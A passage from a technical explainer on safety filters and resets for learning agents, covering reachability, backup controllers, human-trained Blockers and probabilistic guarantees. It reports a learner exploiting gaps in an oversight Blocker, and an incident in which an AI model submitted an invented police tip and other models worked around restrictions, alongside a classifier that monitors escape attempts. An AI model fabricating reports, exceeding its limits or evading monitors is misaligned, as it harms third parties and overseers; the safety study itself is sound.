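**A formula worked out in advance.** For the car, $x \ge v^2/10$ describes the set completely, and a check takes one multiplication and one comparison. Most machines have no formula this simple, so engineers look for a function that is positive on some controlled-invariant set and negative outside it, and they often settle for a set much smaller than the true one. Control barrier functions, a common type, limit how quickly the system may approach the edge of the set, so the mechanism can correct the learner's action gently instead of braking hard. Using such a function takes little computation, but Hsu and colleagues describe finding one for complex machines as an open problem, since the known methods work only for restricted classes of system. The formula also assumes that the surroundings stay as they were during the calculation. If the wall moves,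 the car's formula is easy to adjust, but an aircraft flying among other aircraft needs a new set.

**Reachability analysis.** This method computes the largest recoverable set there is, taking into account every possible controller. It starts from a margin $g(s)$, which measures how far a state is from being unsafe and is negative inside $D$. For the car, $g$ is the distance to the wall. The computation then works backwards in time from a final step $H$, beginning with $V_H(s) = g(s)$:

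$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\ \max_{a}\, \min_{w}\ V_{k+1}\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $w$ stands for disturbances such as wind, and the calculation assumes the worst disturbances within their limits. The values usually stop changing after enough steps. The result, $V(s)$, is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts optimally from $s$ onwards, and the states with $V(s) \ge 0$ make up the largest recoverable set. For the car, $V = x - v^2/10$, the gap that remains after full braking.

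This gives a *value-based check*, which accepts an action if the next state has a value of at least zero. Suppose the car is 11.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s. If the learner accelerates, the car will be 10.19 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s. That state has a value of −0.21 m, so the check rejects the action. If the learner coasts, the value is +0.20 m and the check accepts the action. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) extends such checks from "never enter $D$" to richer rules, such as one that also requires a drone to reach some place eventually. In the paper's flight test, a filter that enforced only safety kept the drone safe but let it break the wider rule.

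The checks are quick, but computing $V$ beforehand is slow. A computer typically stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 divisions per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 cells, while six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A quadcopter has twelve, counting its position, orientation and their rates of change. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but then the check can be wrong.

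**Simulating the backup controller forward.** The mechanism can test one state without knowing the whole set by simulating each proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre, as the first of the two car filters that Oh and colleagues compared did. This method is usually called *model predictive shielding*. For the car at 11.2 m, the mechanism would simulate 0.1 seconds of acceleration and then 2.04 seconds of braking, find that the car needs 10.40 m where only 10.19 m remain, and brake now.

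The computation moves from preparation to operation, and it takes little time. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, measured average times per check of 1.3 milliseconds for a simple robot and 2.6 milliseconds for a car model with eight state variables. A related method that combines backup simulation with barrier functions took 28 milliseconds on the same car model, more than half of the 50 milliseconds between checks. If the car keeps moving during the computation, those 28 milliseconds act as an extra delay, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 28 cm.

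The method assumes an accurate model. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. If the model's uncertainty has known limits, the mechanism can simulate every possible outcome within them and require that all end well, but this takes more computation and leads to more interventions. However, new surroundings require only new inputs to the simulation, whereas a precomputed set would need to be recalculated.

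*Predictive safety filters* plan a new escape route at every check instead of running a fixed manoeuvre. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), they certify an action by finding a feasible path into a small set already known to be safe. Planning can find escapes that a fixed manoeuvre misses, but it requires solving an optimisation problem each time. If the solver finds nothing, the filter can continue with the last plan that worked.

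### Where the simulation has to end

"Recoverable" means safe indefinitely, but a computer can simulate only a limited stretch of time. Suppose the mechanism accepts any action after which the car, if it brakes, does not hit the wall within one second. The car is 11.2 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s when the learner proposes to accelerate, which would leave it 10.19 m away at 10.2 m/s. In one second of simulated braking, the car covers 7.7 m and slows to 5.2 m/s, with 2.49 m left, so the mechanism accepts the acceleration. But stopping from 5.2 m/s takes 2.70 m, so braking can no longer prevent a collision once the car has accelerated.

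Lengthening the simulation helps in this case, but no finite length is enough in general, because the system could always reach an unsafe state just after the simulation ends. The simulation therefore has to end in a state from which the system is already known to stay safe. The car, for example, can end up parked with its brakes on, since it then never reaches the wall. Kim and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a recoverable state. Given a set $S_0$ of safe end states in which the backup controller can hold the system, a state is recoverable over a horizon $T$ if the backup controller avoids every unsafe state until time $T$ and the system is in $S_0$ at time $T$. After that, the backup controller can keep the system safe by holding it in $S_0$.

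The end set can be small. Hobbs and colleagues call such sets seeds of safety, because a simple one, such as all positions at rest, can certify a much larger region through manoeuvres that lead from that region into the set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that many robots can reach such a set just by slowing down. A larger end set takes more preparation but allows a shorter simulation, which reduces computing during operation. Several methods add further requirements. *SAFTER* (2026), which filters a learner's commands during training, combines conditions on the present state, the simulated path, its end and the limits of the motors, and makes the smallest correction that satisfies them all.

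### The least restrictive filter

A mechanism that brakes whenever the car moves is safe but useless. The *least restrictive filter* is at the other extreme. Hsu and colleagues define it using the largest recoverable set, $\Omega^*$, which contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. The filter allows an action if the next state is certain to lie in $\Omega^*$, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps the system there.

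In the car example, at 10 m/s, the intervention with fixed trigger states takes over at 11.41 m whatever the learner is about to do, because it must allow for the worst action. The least restrictive filter checks the action first. It permits coasting down to 11 m, and it doesn't interfere with a learner that is already braking fully even at 10 m, where full braking is only just enough. The intervention with fixed trigger states therefore takes over from the braking learner up to 1.41 m earlier than necessary, but it works without information about the learner's action.

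"Largest" means largest given everything the machine can do, not just what the installed backup controller does. If that controller brakes at only 4 m/s², a car moving at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m, so the filter has to act sooner. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the general rule that a less effective fallback confines the system to a smaller set and forces more interventions, but doesn't reduce safety as long as the mechanism correctly predicts when the fallback will succeed. If the car could also swerve around the wall, $\Omega^*$ would include states from which braking alone couldn't prevent a crash.

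For most robots nobody can compute $\Omega^*$, so the least restrictive filter serves mainly as a benchmark and as an assumption in theorems, including the result of Oh and colleagues on learning under a filter. Forward simulation is more restrictive. The usual check tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work one step from now, so it rejects an action if the escape route is currently closed, even when it is about to open. Kim and colleagues examine a method called *gatekeeper*, which also simulates letting the main controller continue for longer before the backup takes over. It never intervenes at a state where the ordinary check would not. But it has to predict the main controller's actions over that whole period, and its certificate covers only the simulated actions, so it suits a finished controller better than a learner that explores at random.

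### One theorem for all of them

Hsu and colleagues show that a single theorem covers these checks, although they look very different. The theorem describes a safety filter by three parts: a backup controller $\pi_b$; a *monitor* $M(s,a)$, which is nonnegative when it accepts action $a$ in state $s$; and an intervention rule $\phi(s,a)$, which gives the action the system executes. The premises are as follows.

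- *The monitor is never too optimistic.* If $M(s,a) \ge 0$, then $s$ is not an unsafe state, and every state that can follow from $a$, under any disturbance within the stated limits, is recoverable for $\pi_b$.
- *The rule respects the monitor.* If the monitor accepts the backup controller's own action in $s$, then it also accepts the executed action $\phi(s,a)$, whatever the learner proposed.
- *The start is safe.* The monitor accepts the backup controller's action in the initial state.

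The system therefore never enters an unsafe state, for any learner and any disturbance within the limits. The backup controller may never have to act, since the guarantee only requires the filter to ensure that it can always take over safely.

The monitor may be too pessimistic, which leaves a gap in the theorem as stated. For example, a monitor might accept the backup controller's braking at the first check and then, after a fault, reject every action, including braking. This monitor is still never too optimistic, but the second premise no longer applies, because it covers only cases where the monitor accepts the backup's action. A rule that lets the learner accelerate into the wall would then satisfy all three premises. Executing the backup controller's action even when the monitor rejects it closes the gap. The previous check has already established that the present state is recoverable,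 so the backup will work. Filters that switch to the backup after every rejection, as in model predictive shielding, already do this.

The theorem also covers a robot that doesn't know its surroundings, if "state" includes what the robot has seen so far. Hsu and colleagues apply it to a robot in an unmapped but motionless environment. The robot starts at rest, and the filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer stop within the space it has already found to be free. For the car, this means that the range of its sensors limits its speed. If the sensors reach 30 m, a mechanism that allows for the worst action has to intervene above about 16.6 m/s, even on an empty road, because there might be a wall at 31 m.

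### When stopping is not safe

Stopping can keep a robot from hitting a fixed obstacle, but a moving one can still hit it. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with an obstacle as wide as the corridor, moving at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The obstacle hits the robot if it stands still in the hallway or tries to outrun it. The safe end states are a pocket in the side wall and the goal, and the backup controller drives the robot to the pocket and waits there. With the ordinary one-step check, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal.

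An aircraft that can't hover can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues use movements that repeat. A fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit that loops around it at a safe distance with the engines off. These sets of states are controlled-invariant, just as standing still is. A slight push may be enough to move the craft out of a particular orbit, so the backup controller should also steer it back. A circling aircraft also burns fuel. If the model includes the fuel level, the circle is safe only until the tank runs dry, so the end set has to include a landing.

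The set of recoverable states can also change while the machine is moving. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes faults, such as lost road friction, that change what the vehicle can do but not which states are unsafe. A car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s is recoverable with brakes of 5 m/s². If it hits a wet patch and the brakes give only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and becomes unrecoverable, even though the learner made no mistake. Switching to a different set after detecting the fault is too late here, so the designer has to plan for the weaker brakes from the start and trigger at 14.02 m.

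The F-16 fighter has a working example of such an override, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It simulates a recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, and takes over if the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. It is latched, so it keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers also had to keep the system from taking over too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that a takeover less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment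 would not count as a nuisance. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

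## How resets are built

Full braking is a good reset for a car because a stationary car is safe and engineers can predict its stopping distance. Other learning agents need different resets, and how a reset works largely determines how it can fail.

### Back to the start

The *hard reset* that Turchetta and colleagues used on the ten-by-ten pond takes over on every square next to a hole and returns the learner to the start. It requires no information about how the learner reached that square, and the learner is safe after the reset as long as the start is safe.

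Each hard reset erases the learner's progress toward the goal. Suppose the goal is 20 moves away, and each move of an untrained learner has a 0.8 chance of bringing it one square closer and a 0.2 chance of ending on a trigger square. Under the hard reset, the learner needs 20 good moves in a row, which takes about 510 steps on average, counting each rescue as an additional step. If each rescue undid only the last move, the average would be about 30 steps. In the 2020 experiments, learners that trained only under the hard reset never reached the goal when tested alone. Sextro and Loos found the same when they rebuilt the experiment for *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*.

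A simulator can return to the start from anywhere, but a physical process often can't. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) therefore defines a *reset region*, the set of states from which some mechanism can restore the initial conditions. Operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions take place, whereas they can usually reset drones and driving robots during training. If a learner can leave the reset region before it enters a trigger state, the mechanism may take over in time to prevent harm but be unable to restore the initial conditions. The trigger states then have to be placed so that the mechanism takes over before the learner leaves the reset region, as well as before it reaches danger.

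### One step back

The *soft reset* returns the learner to the square it occupied one move earlier. Turchetta and colleagues used two versions, one that takes over within one square of a hole and one that takes over within two. Both allow the learner to enter trigger states an average of 0.1 times per episode, while the hard reset allows no entries.

Strictly speaking, the soft reset doesn't fit their own definition of an intervention, in which the reset distribution $T_i(s' \mid s)$ depends only on the present state. A learner on C2 of the small pond may have come from B2, C3 or D2, and the reset has to send it back to whichever of these it was. The repair is to make the state a pair $(p, s)$ of the previous and the present square:

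$$(p, s) \;\to\; \begin{cases} (s, s') \text{ with probability } P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } s \notin D_i \\ (s, p) & \text{if } s \in D_i \end{cases}$$

The learner moves freely only from squares outside $D_i$, so $p$ is always outside $D_i$ when a rescue happens, and the landing condition holds. The exception is an episode that starts on a trigger square, where there is no previous square to return to. The mechanism has to store $p$, but the learner doesn't need to observe it to be safe. However, C2 leads to C3 in some episodes and to B2 in others, so C2's value is harder to estimate for a learner that observes only $s$.

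A step back also lets the learner repeat its mistake immediately. If a learner on C3 always heads south, it reaches C2 with probability 0.8 and slides sideways out of the column with probability 0.2, so it is rescued four times on average before it leaves the column. Without the slippery ice, it would go back and forth until the time limit or until training changed its policy. Momentum makes this worse because a car's previous state includes its speed. A car put back one metre and still moving at 10 m/s re-enters the trigger states a tenth of a second later.

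Sextro and Loos tested resets that went back one to nine steps. Six steps worked best on the original pond, where trained learners succeeded in 92.1% of attempts, compared with 82.0% for one step. On a larger map, eight worked best. They chose six and eight after testing every length on the same maps, so the comparison somewhat favors the longer resets.

Resetting the learner further back requires a longer log of its past squares, and the log should exclude trigger squares. Otherwise, if the learner was rescued two moves ago, a log of its last six squares would include a trigger square, and a mechanism that counts back through the log might put the learner there.

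Sextro and Loos concluded that safe resets are easier to define than the states that should trigger them. On a pond, a designer can measure the distance to the nearest hole, but there is no such simple rule for continuous states or camera images.

### The lunar lander's funnel

In the second environment that Turchetta and colleagues used, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The map runs from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$ and the pad from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. The simulator's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, places the pad at (0, 0), so $y$ is the height above the pad. The ground on either side is rugged and changes with every episode, and the craft can't sense how far away that ground is. It can land reliably only on the pad, so the trigger states form a funnel that leads there.

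The formulas in the paper contain several apparent slips. With these corrected, the mechanism takes over when

$$\begin{aligned} &-\dot y \ge 0.3 + 10y \ \text{ or } \ |\alpha| \ge 0.5 + 10y && \text{above the pad } (|x| \le 0.2), \\ &y \le a\,(|x| - 0.2) && \text{beside the pad } (|x| > 0.2). \end{aligned}$$

Here $\dot y$ is the vertical speed, which is negative when the craft falls, and $\alpha$ is its tilt in radians. Just above the pad, the craft may fall at a speed of up to 0.3 and tilt by up to half a radian, or about 29 degrees. At a height of 0.1, the limits are already 1.3 for speed and 1.5 for tilt, so the mechanism rarely intervenes until the craft is about to land.

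The number $a$ sets the steepness of the funnel. Turchetta and colleagues built a "narrow" and a "wide" version:

| | $a$ | $a'$ | Takes over below this height, 0.1 beyond the pad | Takes over below this height, at the edge of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 100 | 2 | 16 |
| Wide | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The reset stops the craft's movement and rotation and sets it upright. Above the pad, it lifts the craft by 0.1. Beside the pad, it moves the craft diagonally, up and towards the pad, until it reaches the line $y = a'(|x| - 0.2)$. This line is steeper than the trigger line because $a'$ is larger than $a$, so the new position is outside the trigger states. Under the wide version, for example, a craft that crosses the trigger line at $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.2$ ends up at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.3$.

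The printed version differs in four places. It applies the rule for the right-hand side to every $x > -0.2$, which includes the pad. Its speed test has $\dot y$ instead of $-\dot y$, so it detects a craft that rises too fast but not one that falls too fast. Its tilt test covers only one direction. The printed reset above the pad is $y' = y - 0.1$, which pushes the craft down. A craft falling at a speed of 0.8 triggers the corrected rule at a height of 0.05, and the printed reset would then put it 0.05 below the pad, still in a trigger state. If the program had contained the same errors, learners would probably have crashed on the pad often. Each failed only about once or a few times in training, so the errors are more likely in the text than in the program.

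The design of the wide version also leaves gaps. Flying off the side of the map counts as a failure, but the wide version takes over at the edge only below a height of 0.4. Above that height, a craft can leave the map in a single step, which violates the condition of no one-step entry. Near the pad, the wide trigger line is so low that the ground may rise above it, and the craft can hit a rock before the mechanism acts. The narrow version closes off the sides almost completely. These differences may explain why learners failed more often in training under the wide version than under the narrow one.

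Rescues also keep episodes from ending. A learner that can't crash or land could hover and be rescued forever, especially since the simulator's fuel is infinite. Turchetta and colleagues therefore ended training episodes after 500 steps, with a penalty of 100 points. A well-trained learner needs 150 to 250 steps to land.

### Learning to undo

A designer who can't write a reset by hand can try to train one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* tries to restore the initial state. The reset policy earns reward in states that resemble the initial one, for example when a walking robot stands upright.

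While it trains, the reset policy also learns to estimate $Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a)$, the total reward it can expect if the forward policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the reset policy acts from then on. The mechanism lets the forward policy take the action only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If an action's $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is below the threshold, the reset policy takes over before the action happens. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that the reset will succeed. On the small pond, nothing can bring a learner back out of the hole. Heading east from C2 leads into the hole with probability 0.1, so that move has a value of 0.9 even with a perfect reset policy. Heading south has a value of 0.2. A threshold of 0.95 forbids both moves, whereas a threshold of 0.85 allows the move east, and a learner that often makes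 it will fall in on about one in ten attempts.

The reset policy can fail, particularly early on. If it hasn't reached a safe starting state after $N$ attempts in a row, the method treats the situation as irreversible and requires a manual reset. With a real robot, a person then has to come and pick it up.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation in 2017, mainly by counting manual resets. When a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target, the method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a running robot that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned much more reward, because the learner no longer wasted time at the bottom of the cliff. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut the pusher's manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but reduced its reward by up to a quarter.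 In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

These results depend on how good the value estimates are in unfamiliar states. Most experiments used 20 separately initialised networks to estimate the value, and the reset policy took over if any of the 20 estimates fell below the threshold. With a single network, the pushing robot failed to learn its task and still needed many manual resets.

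The method can't prevent every failure, because the reset policy learns from experience what is irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can't avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

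Being reversible is also different from being safe. In one of the grid worlds, two goals are equally good for the forward policy, but the learner can't leave one of them. The reset policy kept the learner away from that goal. This is useful if the goal is a trap, but the method might also keep a robot from ever finishing a task like gluing two parts together, because the robot couldn't undo its work. Conversely, a robot that bumps into somebody can return to its starting position, but this doesn't undo the bump.

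Later methods rely on more prior knowledge. Daneshmand and colleagues start from a finished recovery controller, and *RECREG* assumes a backup policy that works from every initial state. Brogat-Motte and colleagues require at least one way of controlling the system that they know to be safe and to end in the reset region, and they expand from there. They try a new setting $\theta$ for a run of length $T$ only if, besides passing a similar test for safety, it satisfies

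$$\hat r(\theta, T) - \beta\,\sigma(\theta, T) \ge 1 - \xi.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated probability that the run ends in the reset region, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, $\beta$ is a safety factor, and $\xi$ is the accepted risk of getting stuck. In unexplored areas $\sigma$ is large, so the method avoids them until it has gathered data nearby. This test comes with a proof, unlike the 20 networks in *Leave no Trace*, but the proof requires smooth dynamics and a known limit on how irregular the reset and safety probabilities can be.

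### A human who blocks actions

People can often recognise an imminent accident without being able to describe it in a formula. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch a learner play Atari games. When the human judged an action catastrophic, the game received a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty. Strictly, this is a shield rather than a reset, since it corrects single actions.

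The researchers slowed the games down to give the human overseer time to react, which isn't possible with a moving car. They also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can avert. In Pong, for example, a catastrophe meant the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, and the safe action was always "up", so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game. Because a car has momentum, its overseer would have to be able to tell whether there is still time to brake.

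Nobody can watch a learner for millions of frames, so Saunders and colleagues also used the human's decisions to train a neural network, the *Blocker*. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker replaced the human and monitored the learner for another 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low to avoid missing a catastrophe, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions.

Learners with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where they were not allowed to shoot their own barriers. Learners without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also prevented catastrophes by other learners, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker had to stay in place permanently because, even after mastering Pong, the learner still attempted a catastrophic action about once in a hundred episodes.

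Road Runner was harder. The learner had to avoid dying on the first level, where the main danger is a coyote that chases it. But a player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of that level and collect more points than on the second. The first Blocker worked well until, after 16 million frames, the learner found that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed to recognise this situation because it looked unlike the training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner without oversight.

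The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. In the terms of Proposition 2, each mistake the Blocker makes is a hole in the trigger set. A learner that gains points by getting through these holes is in effect searching for them, so a low error rate on recorded examples is a poor predictor of what will happen in training.

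Labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human needs as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which makes about 4.4 hours. Once the learner has become careful, $\rho$ rises to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a careful learner would take about 110 days. A cautious learner therefore makes its overseer more expensive to replace.

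Later methods get more out of each human intervention. RLIF, for example, gives the learner a negative reward at the moment the human steps in, so the human's actions no longer have to be nearly optimal. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most such systems still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learner, which trains alongside the main one and also decides when to return control. A human remains on hand for emergencies, which is sensible while the second learner can still make the same kind of mistake as the Blocker.

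### Gradual takeover

All of these mechanisms switch abruptly between the learner and its rescuer, which can interfere with learning. Suppose the car is in a trigger state. The mechanism brakes fully whether the learner proposes to accelerate or to brake gently, so the learner gets little information about which proposal was better.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a blend. Their method, AutoSafe, executes the action

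$$\tilde a = (1 - \lambda)\, a_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1 - m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

The margin $m$ is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ comes from a backup controller. The sharpness $p$ determines how late the takeover begins:

| Margin $m$ | $\lambda$ for $p = 1$ | $\lambda$ for $p = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
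| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the learner's action is to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the backup controller's is to brake at 5 m/s², then halfway to the boundary the car slows down at about 0.6 m/s² with $p = 1$ but still speeds up at about 1.5 m/s² with $p = 5$. AutoSafe learns $p$ together with the policy. The blend also multiplies the learner's random exploration by $1 - \lambda$, so the learner explores less as the car nears the boundary.

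Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard switch to the same kind of backup controller. The table shows averages over five training runs, where a higher return is better:

| Task | Hard switch: return | Hard switch: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
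| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The benefit is by far the clearest on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the difference in return is smaller than the spread between runs, and on the glucose task, the hard switch did slightly better.

In another experiment, the backup controller conflicted with the task. It always returned the cart to the centre, while the learner had to hold it 0.1 or 0.2 metres to the side. With the hard switch, takeovers became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's value estimates became unstable. With AutoSafe, takeovers kept declining because $p$ rose and gave the learner more freedom. AutoSafe also worked on a real cart-pole system, where a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, chose actions 50 times a second.

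AutoSafe's safety guarantee comes from a hard trigger at the boundary, where $\lambda$ jumps to 1 and the backup controller acts alone. The trigger is needed because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a mixture of two actions the motors can carry out is also one they can carry out, but it isn't necessarily safe. If the learner steers left around a pillar and the backup controller steers right, an equal mixture goes straight into the pillar. As with any such switch, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model behind the backup controller and the boundary is.

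### Undoing what software has done

A reset seems easy for a program that acts on a computer. The designer saves a *snapshot* of the machine, including its files and memory, and restores it if the program does something harmful. This can recover a deleted file and, unlike a learned reset policy, needs no practice.

A snapshot restores only what it recorded, though. Let the state be a pair $(m, w)$, where $m$ is the contents of the machine and $w$ is everything outside it. Restoring a snapshot $m_0$ has the effect

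$$(m, w) \to (m_0, w).$$

If the harm is in $w$, the reset ends in an unsafe state. For example, restoring a machine after it has sent an email doesn't remove the email from the recipient's inbox. Restoring it may make things worse, because the program loses its record of having sent the email and may send it again.

An incident at the AI company Anthropic shows the problem. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model submitted an invented tip saying it had seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude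 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October.

Restoring a snapshot of the test machine could not have withdrawn the tip. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic noted that they "did not rule out form submissions". This is a gap in the list of unsafe states, like the thin ice on C3. Even a complete list would have been an instruction, which the model could misread or ignore, rather than an override. Anthropic's report also describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get paid data.

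Actions of this kind have to be stopped before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because it ends the task instead of returning control, it works more like an off switch than an intervention. It also might not have caught the false tip, because the model had been deliberately given web access and was using an ordinary form. After the incident, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

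A less drastic option is to delay an action's outside effects. While outgoing emails wait in a queue on the machine for approval by a person or a checking program, they belong to $m$, and restoring a snapshot can still remove them. Delaying doesn't help when the agent needs a response before it can continue. For example, a web form often shows its next page only after the agent submits the first, so the first page has to be approved before the agent submits it.

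## Guarantees that hold only with some probability

Few of these resets work every time. A trained network gets some situations wrong, a camera fails in the rain, and a backup controller may be good but imperfect. In such cases, proofs that rule out every violation no longer apply, leaving only a limit on the probability of a violation. The value of that limit depends heavily on how long the learner trains.

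### How small leaks add up

Suppose that at every step a protected learner has a probability $p$ of one in a million of entering an unsafe state. The probability of at least one violation in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^T \approx 1 - e^{-pT}.$$

Over 1.5 million steps, this comes to about 78%. To lower it to 1%, the designer would have to reduce the leak to about one in 150 million per step.

Such figures are almost impossible to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a leak is no larger than one in a million, the designer needs about three million steps without a violation, which is twice the length of the training run. The test also has to resemble the training. If the learner finds a gap it can exploit for reward, as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner, $p$ rises during training and the earlier measurement no longer applies.

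### A backup that only has to be good from the start

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved a limit of this kind for a method they call SAILR. It uses a backup policy $\mu$ and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of failure if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup acts from then on. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action $a$.
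2. The mechanism calculates how much riskier $a$ is than letting the backup act now, $\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu)$. Here $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the average estimate over the backup's own choices.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold $\eta$ (eta), the backup acts instead. Otherwise the learner's action goes ahead.

SAILR's rule compares the risk of the learner's action with the risk of braking, whereas the threshold in *Leave no Trace* limits the risk itself. When the car is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, braking can no longer prevent a crash, but a limit on total risk would still make the car brake. SAILR's rule lets the learner try any action that is not much riskier than braking, so the learner might swerve around the wall. However, the rule counts only whether the car crashes, so it ignores that braking would make the crash slower.

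"Risk" here is discounted over time, so a failure at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ (gamma) is slightly below 1. This equals the probability of failing before a random stop, if the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so failures much later than that add little to the risk. For example, a learner that always crashes at step 500 has a discounted risk of only 0.7%.

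The guarantee depends on how far the estimate can be too optimistic. Wagener and colleagues call the rule *$\sigma$-admissible* if $\bar Q$ always lies between 0 and $\gamma$ and, for every safe state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \sigma \;\ge\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,a}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big],$$

where $\bar Q$ equals 1 in a state where the learner has just failed. In words, the present estimate may fall short of the average estimate one step later, after discounting, by at most $\sigma$ (sigma). On the pond, suppose the backup never falls in from any square but the hole. Heading east from C2 then has a true risk of $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$. If the estimate is 0.05, $\sigma$ has to be at least 0.049.

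Theorem 2 of the paper limits the risk of the protected learner, whatever policy it follows:

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup's estimated risk, averaged over the starting states. The proof follows this estimate through an episode. The rule lets the learner add at most $\eta$ to it at each step, and the estimate's optimism can hide at most another $\sigma$, so

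$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s_{t+1},\mu)\big] \;\le\; \bar Q(s_t,\mu) + \sigma + \eta.$$

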